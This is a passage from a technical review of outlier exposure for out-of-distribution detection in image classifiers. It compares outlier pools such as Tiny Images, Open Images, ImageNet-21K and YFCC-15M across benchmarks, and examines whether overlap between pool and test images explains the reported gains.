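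Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that Tiny Images works "somewhat better" and that the search for an equally good and ethically acceptable replacement continues. They attributed the advantage to CIFAR being drawn from the same collection. "Somewhat" understates the advantage in the near-OOD test on CIFAR-10 but fits the CIFAR-100 results.

### A cleaner swap

The comparison by Meinke and colleagues is smaller but better controlled. They trained a separate ResNet-18 themselves with outlier exposure for each pool, and they describe no other change between the two versions. They compared both with the same plain classifier. Their main measure was AUROC, so higher is better in this table.

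| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, no pool | CIFAR-10, Open Images | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, no pool | CIFAR-100, Open Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR set | 90.0 | 91.1 | 96.1 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.8 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 93.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 76.4 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Smooth noise | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 97.6 |

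The near-OOD results stand out again. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, exposure to Tiny Images raises the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images by 6.1 points, and exposure to Open Images raises it by 1.1. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, Tiny Images adds 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 images and Open Images adds nothing. Open Images is slightly ahead on classrooms and smooth noise. Averaging the four tests would hide most of this, since the two pools' means for the CIFAR-100 classifier are 92.3% and 92.9%.

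The benefit of Tiny Images for CIFAR-100 is easier to see here than in the FPR95 results of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Their AUROC results also show this benefit, though the gap is smaller. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 76.0% with Open Images and 79.5% with Tiny Images. At the strict threshold used for FPR95, both classifiers accept most CIFAR-10 images, even though the one trained with Tiny Images ranks them better overall.

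To save computing time, Meinke and colleagues used only 1,000 images from each test set, or 300 for classrooms. With so few images, chance can move these near-OOD scores by roughly half a point to one point in either direction. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training with Tiny Images five times, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gaps of five and six points between the pools for these networks. The two papers share three authors, so their results aren't fully independent.

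The choice of pool barely affected classification accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.9% with Open Images and 95.5% with Tiny Images, and on CIFAR-100 it was 77.3% with both.

### How the order of methods changes

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several methods with both pools. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had a better published mean than energy-based fine-tuning when the pool was Open Images (35.0% against 35.9%), but a worse one when it was Tiny Images (34.9% against 33.0%).

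Both results are less firm than they look. With Open Images as the pool, the two methods tie on the five shared tests, at 26.55% and 26.54%. Outlier exposure's published lead of 0.9 points comes from the additional test on Tiny Images pictures and is about the size of the standard deviation between training runs. With Tiny Images as the pool, energy-based fine-tuning still leads by about three points on the shared tests.

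The next table extends the comparison to classifiers with an extra outlier class or a separate ID-or-outlier output. Either the extra class or the separate output can be used to detect outliers, alone or together with the probability of the most likely known class. The figures are mean FPR95 in percent, recalculated over the six shared tests for CIFAR-10 and the five for CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Open Images | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Open Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images |
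|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 10.7 | 5.1 | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 12.7 | 5.8 | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Extra class, outlier probability only | 12.6 | 4.5 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Extra class, top known-class probability | 11.8 | 4.4 | 24.4 | 29.4 |
| Separate output only | 13.8 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 25.9 |
| Separate output and class confidence | 11.5 | 4.4 | 24.2 | 26.1 |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure ranks first of the six methods with Open Images and fifth with Tiny Images. On CIFAR-100, the extra outlier class used alone drops from first to fourth when Tiny Images replaces Open Images. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, which is another reason not to rank methods from an experiment with one pool.

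For CIFAR-10, the pool matters more than the method. The six methods' results span about three points with Open Images and 1.4 points with Tiny Images, while changing the pool shifts each method's result by 5.5 to 9.3 points. The worst method with Tiny Images (5.8%) does better than the best with Open Images (10.7%). For CIFAR-100, the pool and the method matter about equally. The methods' results span 5.5 points with one pool and 3.7 with the other, and changing the pool shifts each result by 0.8 to 7.0 points.

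### Why some methods depend more on the pool

Detectors that rely only on p(ID|x) can be badly wrong on outliers that the pool does not represent, a weakness that does not show in the averages. A classifier's confidence in its known classes comes partly from the ID labels and gives some protection when the pool represents the outliers poorly.

When a CIFAR-10 network used only its separate ID-or-outlier output to detect CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC was 94.8% after training with Tiny Images and 68.3% with Open Images. Multiplying that output by the top class probability raised the Open Images figure to 89.7%. For a CIFAR-100 network trained with Open Images and detecting CIFAR-10 images, the output alone scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, and the product scored 75.5%.

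Energy-based fine-tuning has the same weakness, despite its different formula. Training pushes the energy score towards one value on ID images and another on pool images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal score for an image lies between these values at a point set by p(ID|x). This ideal score therefore ranks images in the same order as an ideal ID-or-outlier output, regardless of how clear their class is. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, energy-based fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 76.9% on CIFAR-100 images with Open Images and 93.8% with Tiny Images, compared with 89.6% for the plain classifier.

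Ordinary outlier exposure includes class confidence in its score, which may be why its near-OOD results with Open Images stay close to those of a plain classifier. When the likely outliers are unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend an extra class or a separate output, scored by p(ID|x) multiplied by the top class probability. This seems sensible when the pool's quality is uncertain, because the penalty with a good pool is small. This score's mean for CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images is as low as any in the table.

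Having few labels can matter more than the choice of pool. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the class labels for only every tenth CIFAR-10 training image. Outlier exposure, which could use only those labelled images as ID data, failed with both pools. Its mean FPR95 over the six shared tests was 86.7% with Open Images and 87.5% with Tiny Images. A network with a separate output could also learn from the unlabelled ID images. Combined with class confidence, it averaged 24.2% with Open Images and 12.4% with Tiny Images, so Tiny Images again gave about half the error.

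### House numbers as the pool

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was a poor outlier pool for CIFAR-10, but the published means understate its small benefit. Bitterwolf and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 63.73% for outlier exposure with SVHN and 64.62% with no pool, but the two means cover different tests. The no-pool row repeats the numbers from the Tiny Images experiment in their original order, although the column headings have changed. With the numbers matched to the correct tests, the mean without a pool is about 66.4%, so outlier exposure with SVHN lowers the mean FPR95 by less than three points.

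All three pools share five tests: classrooms, the two kinds of noise, CIFAR-100 images and celebrity faces. The CIFAR-10 classifier averages 64.9% on these tests with house numbers as the pool, 10.9% with Open Images and 5.8% with Tiny Images. The older plain classifier, which has no pool, averages 67.5%. A varied photograph collection clearly helps, even one less suitable than Tiny Images.

Open Images does less well on the near-OOD test, where its nearly nine million varied photographs improve on a pool of house numbers by only 6.5 points. The classifier accepts 54.1% of CIFAR-100 images with Open Images as the pool, compared with 60.6% with house numbers and 26.1% with Tiny Images.

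For CIFAR-100, house numbers improve the mean over six tests only because of smooth noise, where acceptance drops from 65.8% to 15.9%. The six-test mean falls from 81.6%, recalculated in the same way, to 73.9%, but the mean over the other five tests rises slightly, from 84.7% to 85.5%.

The results on uniform noise show how arbitrarily a network can behave on inputs unlike its training data. Two CIFAR-10 networks were trained with house numbers as outliers. The one with an extra outlier class accepted all the uniform noise when scored by that class. The one with a separate output accepted none of it when scored by that output combined with class confidence, but all of it when scored by the output alone. All three scoring methods detected new house numbers almost perfectly.

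A developer might not notice a failure like this before deployment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 94.8% with outlier exposure, and the detector would have looked excellent in a test on images from the same source as the pool.

### Other comparisons, including recent ones

A smaller pool can work better than a much larger one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compares 300K Random Images, which contains 300,000 thumbnails, with YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million Flickr photographs, as pools for small-image classifiers. Outlier exposure works better with 300K Random Images, which the paper links to that pool's closer overlap with the test outliers.

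A comparison in *RODEO* (2025) suggests that the value of a photograph pool depends on the ID data. The paper proposes outliers adapted to each ID dataset and compares them with Gaussian noise and a fixed pool of ImageNet pictures. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 64.4% with noise, 87.3% with ImageNet and 87.4% with the adapted outliers, so adapting the outliers adds almost nothing. On CT scans of the head, the corresponding scores are 59.0%, 61.8% and 87.3%. ImageNet is only slightly better than noise there, presumably because everyday photographs look so unlike scans that the network learns little from telling them apart. On MVTec-AD, a collection of pictures of manufactured objects with and without defects, the adapted outliers do worse than ImageNet, scoring 61.5% compared with 64.6%.

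Li and colleagues found a similar limit in their CIFAR-10 experiment with TIN-597, where exposure did not improve detection of the handwritten digits in MNIST. They attribute this to how much the digits differ from natural photographs, and see it as a sign that outlier exposure is sensitive to the choice of pool. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with a second pool. A large difference in appearance does not always prevent a benefit, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found that exposure to ordinary photographs helped a house-number classifier reject emojis.

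## What serves as a pool for full-sized photographs?

Most pools for CIFAR classifiers contain 32×32 images, whereas classifiers for ordinary photographs usually take 224×224 images. Enlarging a tiny image to that size spreads each pixel over a patch seven pixels wide, so a network could recognise the outliers by their blur without learning anything about what they show. Shrinking the photographs to 32×32 would lose detail that the classifier needs.

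A second difficulty is that a random photograph of a kitchen or a street probably shows at least one class from ImageNet-1K, the usual ID dataset for full-sized photographs. Its 1,000 classes include toasters, bananas, umbrellas and traffic lights. Images already chosen as outliers have this problem too. The NINCO project, which built a test set for ImageNet-1K classifiers, took 400 images from each of several popular outlier sets and discarded every image that contained an ImageNet-1K object. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), 383 images remained from a set of plant photographs, but only 235 from a set called IN1k-OOD.

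### Early success and a failure

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on two datasets of larger images, using ImageNet-22K minus the ImageNet-1K images as the pool. The datasets were Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes at 64×64 pixels, and Places365, which has 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. With outliers as the positive class, exposure cut the average FPR95 from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet and from 63.5% to 28.2% for Places365. AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet and from 66.5% to 90.6% for Places365. FPR95 fell by 52 and 35 points on these datasets, compared with 24 to 25 points on the two CIFAR sets.

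In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues left outlier exposure out of a comparison because the method's inventors had not managed to make it work on ImageNet-1K at 224×224 pixels. Hendrycks is the first author of both this paper and the one that introduced outlier exposure, so the report is close to a first-hand account, but it includes no figures or explanation.

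Image size is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the method had worked on Places365, which also has large photographs. The number and variety of the classes may matter more. The two parts of the training objective conflict more when the pool's images resemble the known classes more closely, and with 1,000 classes, nearly any varied pool contains images that resemble some of them.

### Removing the known classes from ImageNet-21K

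ImageNet-21K, which some papers call ImageNet-22K, is the obvious pool for an ImageNet-1K classifier because it has the same kind of photographs and about 20 times as many classes. But it contains ImageNet-1K, and deleting those 1,000 classes leaves many pictures of the same things under other names. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) gives several examples. ImageNet-1K includes "brown bear" but not the broader class "bear". "Hen" has two identifiers, only one of which is in ImageNet-1K. Most photographs of pool tables also show pool balls, and only one of the two is an ImageNet-1K class.

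A stricter filter uses WordNet to remove every class that is broader or narrower than a known one. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) applied this filter and removed classes with fewer than 200 images, which left 12,563 classes. But as with TIN-597, such a filter can leave in classes that look like known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) raises the problem of pairs such as violin and viola, which a person labelling photographs can easily confuse. It excluded all living things as well as the broader and narrower classes, which left 5,074 candidates. Checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so it compared each candidate only with its closest relatives in WordNet.

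These three papers cleaned ImageNet-21K to make test sets. A pool can tolerate more mistakes, but Lei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that even 5% contamination measurably worsens results.

Recent papers that train on ImageNet-21K use ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version that Ridnik and colleagues prepared in 2021. They designed it for pretraining networks rather than as an outlier pool, so anyone who uses it as a pool still has to deal with its overlap with ImageNet-1K.

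### What classifiers gain from ImageNet-21K-P

The broadest comparison with this pool is in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced RecOE. It follows the protocol of *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023), whose method, DivOE, alters pool images in small steps to bring them closer to the ID data. The classifier is a ResNet-50, and the test outliers are plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The table gives selected results in percent, with ID images as the positives.

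| Method | Uses the pool | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 75.2 | 76.7 | 68.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 49.5 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| KPCA (CoRP) | No | 48.6 | 87.5 | 68.7 |
| MixOE | Yes | 70.1 | 78.9 | 76.2 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Yes | 66.9 | 79.9 | 74.2 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 61.9 | 81.6 | 75.9 |
| DivOE | Yes | 60.1 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
| VPC | Yes | 56.5 | 84.7 | 76.1 |
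| RecOE, classifier frozen | Yes | 46.8 | 88.2 | 68.7 |
| RecOE | Yes | 36.3 | 91.1 | 75.7 |

Ordinary outlier exposure beats MSP by 13 points, but its classifier is also seven points more accurate. Exposure does not normally raise accuracy, so the gain in accuracy probably comes from the four extra epochs of training on ImageNet. The table has no baseline with the same extra training but without the pool, so it is unclear how much of the 13 points the pool contributed.

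Mahalanobis++ and KPCA need no pool. They measure how well an image's features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, fit those of the ID data. Both do better than every method that uses a pool except RecOE, even with the less accurate classifier.

RecOE also works on features. It learns two subspaces, each defined by a few directions in feature space. During training, it fits one subspace to the ID images and the other to the pool, and penalises either subspace for also describing the other group well. To score a new image, it rebuilds the image's features from each subspace and subtracts the ID subspace's error from the pool subspace's error, with a low score indicating an outlier.

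The version with a frozen classifier gives the cleanest estimate of the pool's effect, because it uses the same network as MSP, Mahalanobis++ and KPCA. It improves on KPCA by only 1.8 points. Training the whole network adds another 10.5 points, but that gain again combines the effect of the pool with that of extra training on ImageNet.

RecOE's advantage is also uneven. On near-OOD tests its FPR95 is 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for VPC and 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD tests it is 31.5%, slightly worse than Mahalanobis++ at 27.9%. Near-OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K often consist of ImageNet-21K classes, so a pool from the same collection could help most on these tests.

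RecOE's lead over outlier exposure in FPR95 shrinks from 25.6 points to 5.6 in the test with only 100 known classes and a pool of 800 others. The researchers conclude that the method does not depend solely on a diverse pool like ImageNet-21K-P. The smaller lead suggests that it may still depend considerably on such a pool, although the in-distribution data also changed.

A result of about 36% on ImageNet-1K was already reached in 2024, when *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* lowered the best FPR95 from 50.7% to 36.6% by training with auxiliary outliers. Its method uses a Hopfield network, a kind of memory model, to measure how much an image differs from stored examples. The main RecOE comparison leaves this method out, so it is hard to say whether pool-based detection on ImageNet-1K improved between 2024 and 2026.

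### ImageNet-200 and its pool of 800 classes

Zhang and colleagues avoided the shortage of unfamiliar objects by training the classifier on fewer classes. Their ImageNet-200 benchmark uses 200 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and the other 800 as the pool, called ImageNet-800. Because the ID images and the pool come from the same source, a network is unlikely to separate them by traces of image processing.

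The near-OOD tests are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes. The far-OOD tests are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O. The table compares the results with those for CIFAR, where the pool was TIN-597. All figures are AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18, averaged over three training runs.

| ID data | Near-OOD, MSP alone | Near-OOD, with exposure | Far-OOD, MSP alone | Far-OOD, with exposure |
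|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure raises near-OOD detection by 1.5 points but lowers far-OOD detection by 1.1 points and accuracy from 86.4% to 85.8%. RegMixup, a data augmentation method that uses no outliers, achieves about half of the near-OOD gain (reaching 84.1%) and also improves far-OOD detection (to 90.8%) and accuracy (to 87.3%). ASH, which changes only how the score is computed on an ordinary classifier, reaches 93.9% on the far-OOD tests.

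The contrast supports the suspicion that the CIFAR networks did well on near-OOD images partly by recognising ImageNet pictures. That shortcut doesn't work on ImageNet-200, where the gain nearly disappears even though SSB-hard comes from the same large collection as the pool. Larger images and more varied classes could also explain the smaller gain, and the benchmark does not separate these causes.

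Zhang and colleagues set no pool for ImageNet-1K, for two reasons. First, they found it hard to collect images that do not overlap with the test outliers. SSB-hard alone uses 980 classes of ImageNet-21K. Second, no method trained with outliers had shown success on ImageNet-1K. If the results of Hopfield Boosting and RecOE hold up, the second reason no longer applies, but the first still does.

### OpenImage-O is a test set

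Wang and colleagues selected OpenImage-O from Open Images in 2022 as a set of test outliers for ImageNet-1K classifiers. It is easily confused with Open Images itself, whose images Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank for CIFAR.

None of the ImageNet papers discussed here trains on OpenImage-O. OpenOOD v1.5 comes closest, because Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,763 of its images for validation. The benchmark's software tries several settings for each detector and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the validation images. The network is not trained on these images, but they influence the detector's settings. The rest of OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD tests. The benchmark limits the advantage of this tuning by requiring validation and test outliers to have different categories. Both still come from the same collection, so a setting that happens to suit Open Images photographs could look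 slightly better than it is.

Training on OpenImage-O would make it useless as a test set. The rest of Open Images could provide a much larger pool, but someone would first have to remove images that contain ImageNet-1K objects or are too similar to the test set.

### Scene photographs and Flickr as pools

Researchers can use a different photograph collection and accept some overlap instead of filtering ImageNet-21K. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han tried this with Places and with the Flickr collection YFCC-15M. They used ResNet-50 classifiers and took the largest logit as the score.

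They tested an ImageNet-1K classifier on ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K. They also tested classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types on categories left out of training. Another test checked whether the ImageNet classifier could flag images of its own classes when they were corrupted, for example by blur (ImageNet-C), or rendered in artistic styles (ImageNet-R). The table gives AUROC in percent. Each of the first four rows averages the results of an easy test and a hard test.

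| Test | No pool | Places | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 77.7 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| New bird species | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| New car models | 88.1 | 84.9 | 77.7 |
| New aircraft types | 86.6 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Artistic images (ImageNet-R) | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Mean of the ten tests | 82.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| Published mean | 82.7 | 78.9 | 71.5 |

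The published means for the two pools are slightly lower than the means calculated from the individual scores. The recalculated mean for YFCC-15M is 2.5 points higher, which weakens the result but doesn't reverse it.

On new ImageNet classes, the test closest to the usual purpose of outlier exposure, Places helps a little and YFCC-15M hurts a little. The big losses are on birds, cars and aircraft. Training with a pool of holiday pictures doesn't teach a network to tell one kind of sparrow from another, and may weaken the features it already uses for that. The last two tests are harder to interpret, because many users would want a classifier to recognise a blurred dog rather than reject it.

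Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the poor results to the distance between the pools and the test outliers. Their results are an exception to the conclusion of the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) that methods with access to outliers generally do better because they learn from more data.

Outlier exposure had already run into problems with classifiers for closely related classes. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on such classes, then trained them for ten more epochs with an outlier pool that excluded related images. Ordinary outlier exposure and energy-based fine-tuning both made it harder to detect new classes of the same kind. MixOE, which blends ID images with outliers to fill the space between them, improved detection of both similar and very different outliers. Its advantage seems specific to closely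 related classes, since it did worse than ordinary outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K in the RecOE comparison.

### Words as outliers for pretrained models

OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions so that an image and a matching text get similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. A user can classify a photograph without further training by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. Auxiliary outliers can therefore be words as well as images. NegLabel, for example, adds a long list of labels outside the known classes and treats an image as an outlier if it matches those labels better than the known ones.

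*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduced EOE, which prompts a language model for the names of likely outliers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested EOE with GPT-3.5. The prompt for easy tests asked for broad domains, while the prompt for hard tests asked for specific things that look like the known classes.

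A list of words avoids two drawbacks of photograph pools, since it has no resizing traces and shows no identifiable people. However, someone still has to choose the outliers. Picking a prompt to suit the test requires knowing in advance whether the outliers will be near or far, which nobody knows in real use.

Some methods also adjust the model, using very few pictures. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses four photographs per ImageNet-1K class, or 4,000 in all. It takes 256 random crops from each, selects 32, and trains for three epochs with 10,000 negative text labels. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) pushes artificial features away from the descriptions of the known classes. The method is designed mainly to catch a classifier's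 mistakes, but with ImageNet as the ID data it also lowered FPR95 on outliers by 4.5 points and raised AUROC by 0.6.

Photograph pools have been less useful for CLIP. Wang, Vaze and Han fine-tuned CLIP by outlier exposure with YFCC-15M and found no consistent relation between detection performance and the pool's distance from the test outliers. CLIP had already been pretrained on those 15 million photographs, and the researchers suspect that treating them as outliers damaged its embeddings.

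A few well-chosen outliers can greatly improve a pretrained network's ability to detect outliers. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found this with a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, but its training and test outliers both came from CIFAR-10. This setup suits a user who already knows which outliers to expect, but it provides little evidence about detecting unfamiliar ones.

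Pretraining may work as a hidden form of outlier exposure. On the ImageNet-OOD test set, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* lists an FPR95 of 64.1% for a ResNet-50 and 18.8% for EVA02-L, a large pretrained network. Such networks have learned from huge collections that may include the classes used as test outliers. A detector built on one can therefore benefit from outside images even if its designer never chose an outlier pool.

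Hard outliers are still difficult to detect even with pretraining, though. On the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, which come from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, the best FPR95 was 65.0%. Mahalanobis++ achieved this without a pool or a list of words.

### Generated outliers

Making artificial outliers also avoids the shortage of clean photographs. VOS and its successor NPOS, from *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), do this by creating features inside the network, without producing images. Zhang and colleagues tested both on ImageNet-200 alongside methods that use real outliers and methods that use none. The table gives AUROC in percent.

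| Method | Outliers in training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Outlier exposure | ImageNet-800 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| VOS | Artificial features | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| CIDER | None | 80.6 | 90.7 |
| NPOS | Artificial features | 79.4 | 94.5 |

NPOS has the best far-OOD score of the five and the worst near-OOD score, the reverse of outlier exposure. Part of the difference comes from its training, which leaves out the final classification layer. CIDER also leaves out that layer but uses no artificial outliers, so it is a better baseline for NPOS than MSP. NPOS scores 3.8 points higher than CIDER on far-OOD images and 1.2 points lower on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues could not run VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1K because both needed too much computing power.

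Other methods generate whole pictures. Dream-OOD, from *Dream the Impossible* (2023), uses a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, to produce realistic outliers for a classifier of 100 random ImageNet classes. The paper tests it on the usual outlier images of plants, scenes and textures, which are mostly unlike the objects in those classes.

*RODEO* uses CLIP to steer the generator towards labels that are close to the ID data but outside it. A generated picture can still show a known class, so the method discards any picture that CLIP finds too similar to the ID label, with a cutoff set using ImageNet. Since this extra work helped on head scans but not on CIFAR-10, generation seems most worthwhile when no large photograph collection resembles the ID images.

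Generated pictures still raise the objection about consent, because an image generator has usually learned from a large web collection. *BootOOD* (2025) uses no outside images and instead derives artificial outlier features from the ID features. The paper argues that even a carefully chosen pool may miss the fine distinctions that matter for near-OOD images, and that making one classifier handle a wide variety of outliers can lower its accuracy on the known classes. The results with birds, cars and aircraft support the first point. On the second, ordinary exposure lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200 by only about half a percentage point.

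## Are the gains explained by overlap between pool and test images?

Outlier exposure is meant to help with outliers that nobody anticipated. If the test outliers resemble the pool, a classifier can score well by rejecting the kinds of images it was trained to reject, and the score overstates how well it would perform in use. Pool and test data can overlap in several ways, one of which makes results worse.

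The simplest kind of overlap is the same image appearing in both the pool and the test set. 80 Million Tiny Images contains the CIFAR-100 photographs, so a CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to the raw collection would train on outliers that are also used to test it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore removed those photographs.

The pool and the test set can share categories even when they share no images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a thousand beaver images in its outlier pool learns to reject beavers, and is then tested on different beaver images from CIFAR-100.

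Pool and test images can also share a source and a style without sharing any category. TIN-597 and the Tiny ImageNet test set share no classes, but both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so any feature that distinguishes such photographs from CIFAR images is present in both.

The pool may contain objects from the classifier's own classes, such as cats in a pool for CIFAR-10. Training on them as outliers lowers the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10's cats, so this overlap cannot explain a gain.

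Overlap in categories is easy to create by accident. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used ChatGPT to propose 90 kinds of outlier without reference to the test sets, and 20 of them were in those sets. Papers also differ on whether the original method allows overlap. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes it as permitting partial overlap between pool and test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues define the pool as disjoint from the test outliers, but for CIFAR they enforced this only by deleting shared images, so the 2026 description is fairly close to their practice.

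### The comparison of 300K Random Images and YFCC-15M

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han make the fullest case that overlap explains the gains. They trained ResNet-18 networks with no pool, with 300K Random Images and with the Flickr collection YFCC-15M, and averaged five runs of each.

Six of their tests use CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a different dataset as the outliers. The other four are open-set splits, in which a classifier learns only some classes and must reject others from the same or a closely related dataset. In the first split, the known and unknown classes are both from CIFAR-10. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes and must reject 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The last split divides the Tiny ImageNet classes into known and unknown. The table gives AUROC in percent with MSP as the score.

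| Test | No pool | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.7 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Textures | 91.4 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 95.5 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 94.9 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 94.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 90.8 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Mean of the six | 93.4 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 split | 91.8 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
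| CIFAR+10 | 93.8 | 99.3 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 88.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet split | 79.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Mean of the four | 88.9 | 93.2 | 87.5 |

Wang, Vaze and Han conclude that outlier exposure may succeed because the pool is similar to the test outliers. They add that a pool that similar is available for small benchmarks but hard to find for large, realistic ones.

The six standard tests support the overlap explanation less than the paper suggests. YFCC-15M achieves about four fifths of the gain of 300K Random Images (4.1 points out of 5.2) and does better on textures and Places365. 300K Random Images was filtered to remove scene classes, yet it still raised AUROC on Places365 by 6.5 points, so most of the gain on that test probably doesn't depend on shared categories. YFCC-15M has no such filter, and Flickr users photograph plenty of scenery, so shared categories may account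 for roughly the 2.3 points by which it leads on Places365.

Subject matter cannot explain the other scene results, though, because YFCC-15M brings no gain on iSUN or the resized LSUN images, which show scenes as Places365 does. Image processing seems a more likely cause, at least for the resized LSUN images, which Zhang and colleagues excluded from their benchmark because of obvious artefacts.

The two pools differ most on the three CIFAR splits. 300K Random Images adds between 4.5 and 8.5 points, while YFCC-15M makes detection slightly worse than using no pool. If the filter on 300K Random Images worked, the pool contains none of the test categories, so shared categories do not explain this gain either. However, the pool and the test outliers both come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

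But the pool shares that source with the ID images too. It may therefore help because it looks like the test outliers, or because it looks like the ID images, so the network cannot separate pool images from ID images by format and has to learn something about content. The second would be a legitimate strength of the pool. A CIFAR-10 classifier rejects CIFAR-100 images much better after exposure to Tiny Images than to Open Images (26% accepted against 54%), which is consistent with both explanations. So is the result on the Tiny ImageNet split, where 300K Random Images doesn't help and neither the ID images nor the outliers come from Tiny Images.

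### What the feature-space distances add

Wang, Vaze and Han also measured how close each pool is to each set of test outliers by comparing features that a network extracted from the images. For their first measure, they scaled all feature vectors to the same length, found the pool images nearest to each test outlier, and averaged the distances. A small value means that most test outliers have close neighbours in the pool.

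The second measure is a deep-kernel version of the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets as wholes. It adds the average similarity of images within the pool to the average similarity within the test set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is about zero if the sets are alike and grows as they diverge. Detection got worse as the pool and the test outliers grew further apart by both measures.

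They also searched a mixture of ID and pool images for the nearest neighbours of individual test outliers. The neighbours came from the pool on the small benchmarks, but were often ID images on the large ones, where outlier exposure had done badly.

This evidence is correlational, with some risk of circularity. The researchers searched for neighbours using networks trained by outlier exposure. Such a network has learned to treat pool images alike, and it may place a test image near them because it rejects that image too. Closeness in the features would then result from good detection rather than cause it. A network trained on neither pool would give a cleaner measurement. The correlation also did not appear consistently when the same researchers fine-tuned CLIP.

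Their supplementary results for CIFAR-100 are also hard to explain by overlap alone. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, exposure raised AUROC from 83.6% to 93.9% on house numbers and from 78.4% to 87.8% on textures, but lowered it from 79.1% to 74.7% on iSUN and from 79.6% to 73.1% on the resized LSUN images. The pool was presumably 300K Random Images again. If so, the pool and iSUN images were the same as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where AUROC on iSUN rose four points. Resemblance between the pool and iSUN cannot by itself explain a gain with one classifier and a loss with the other, so the ID data must matter too.

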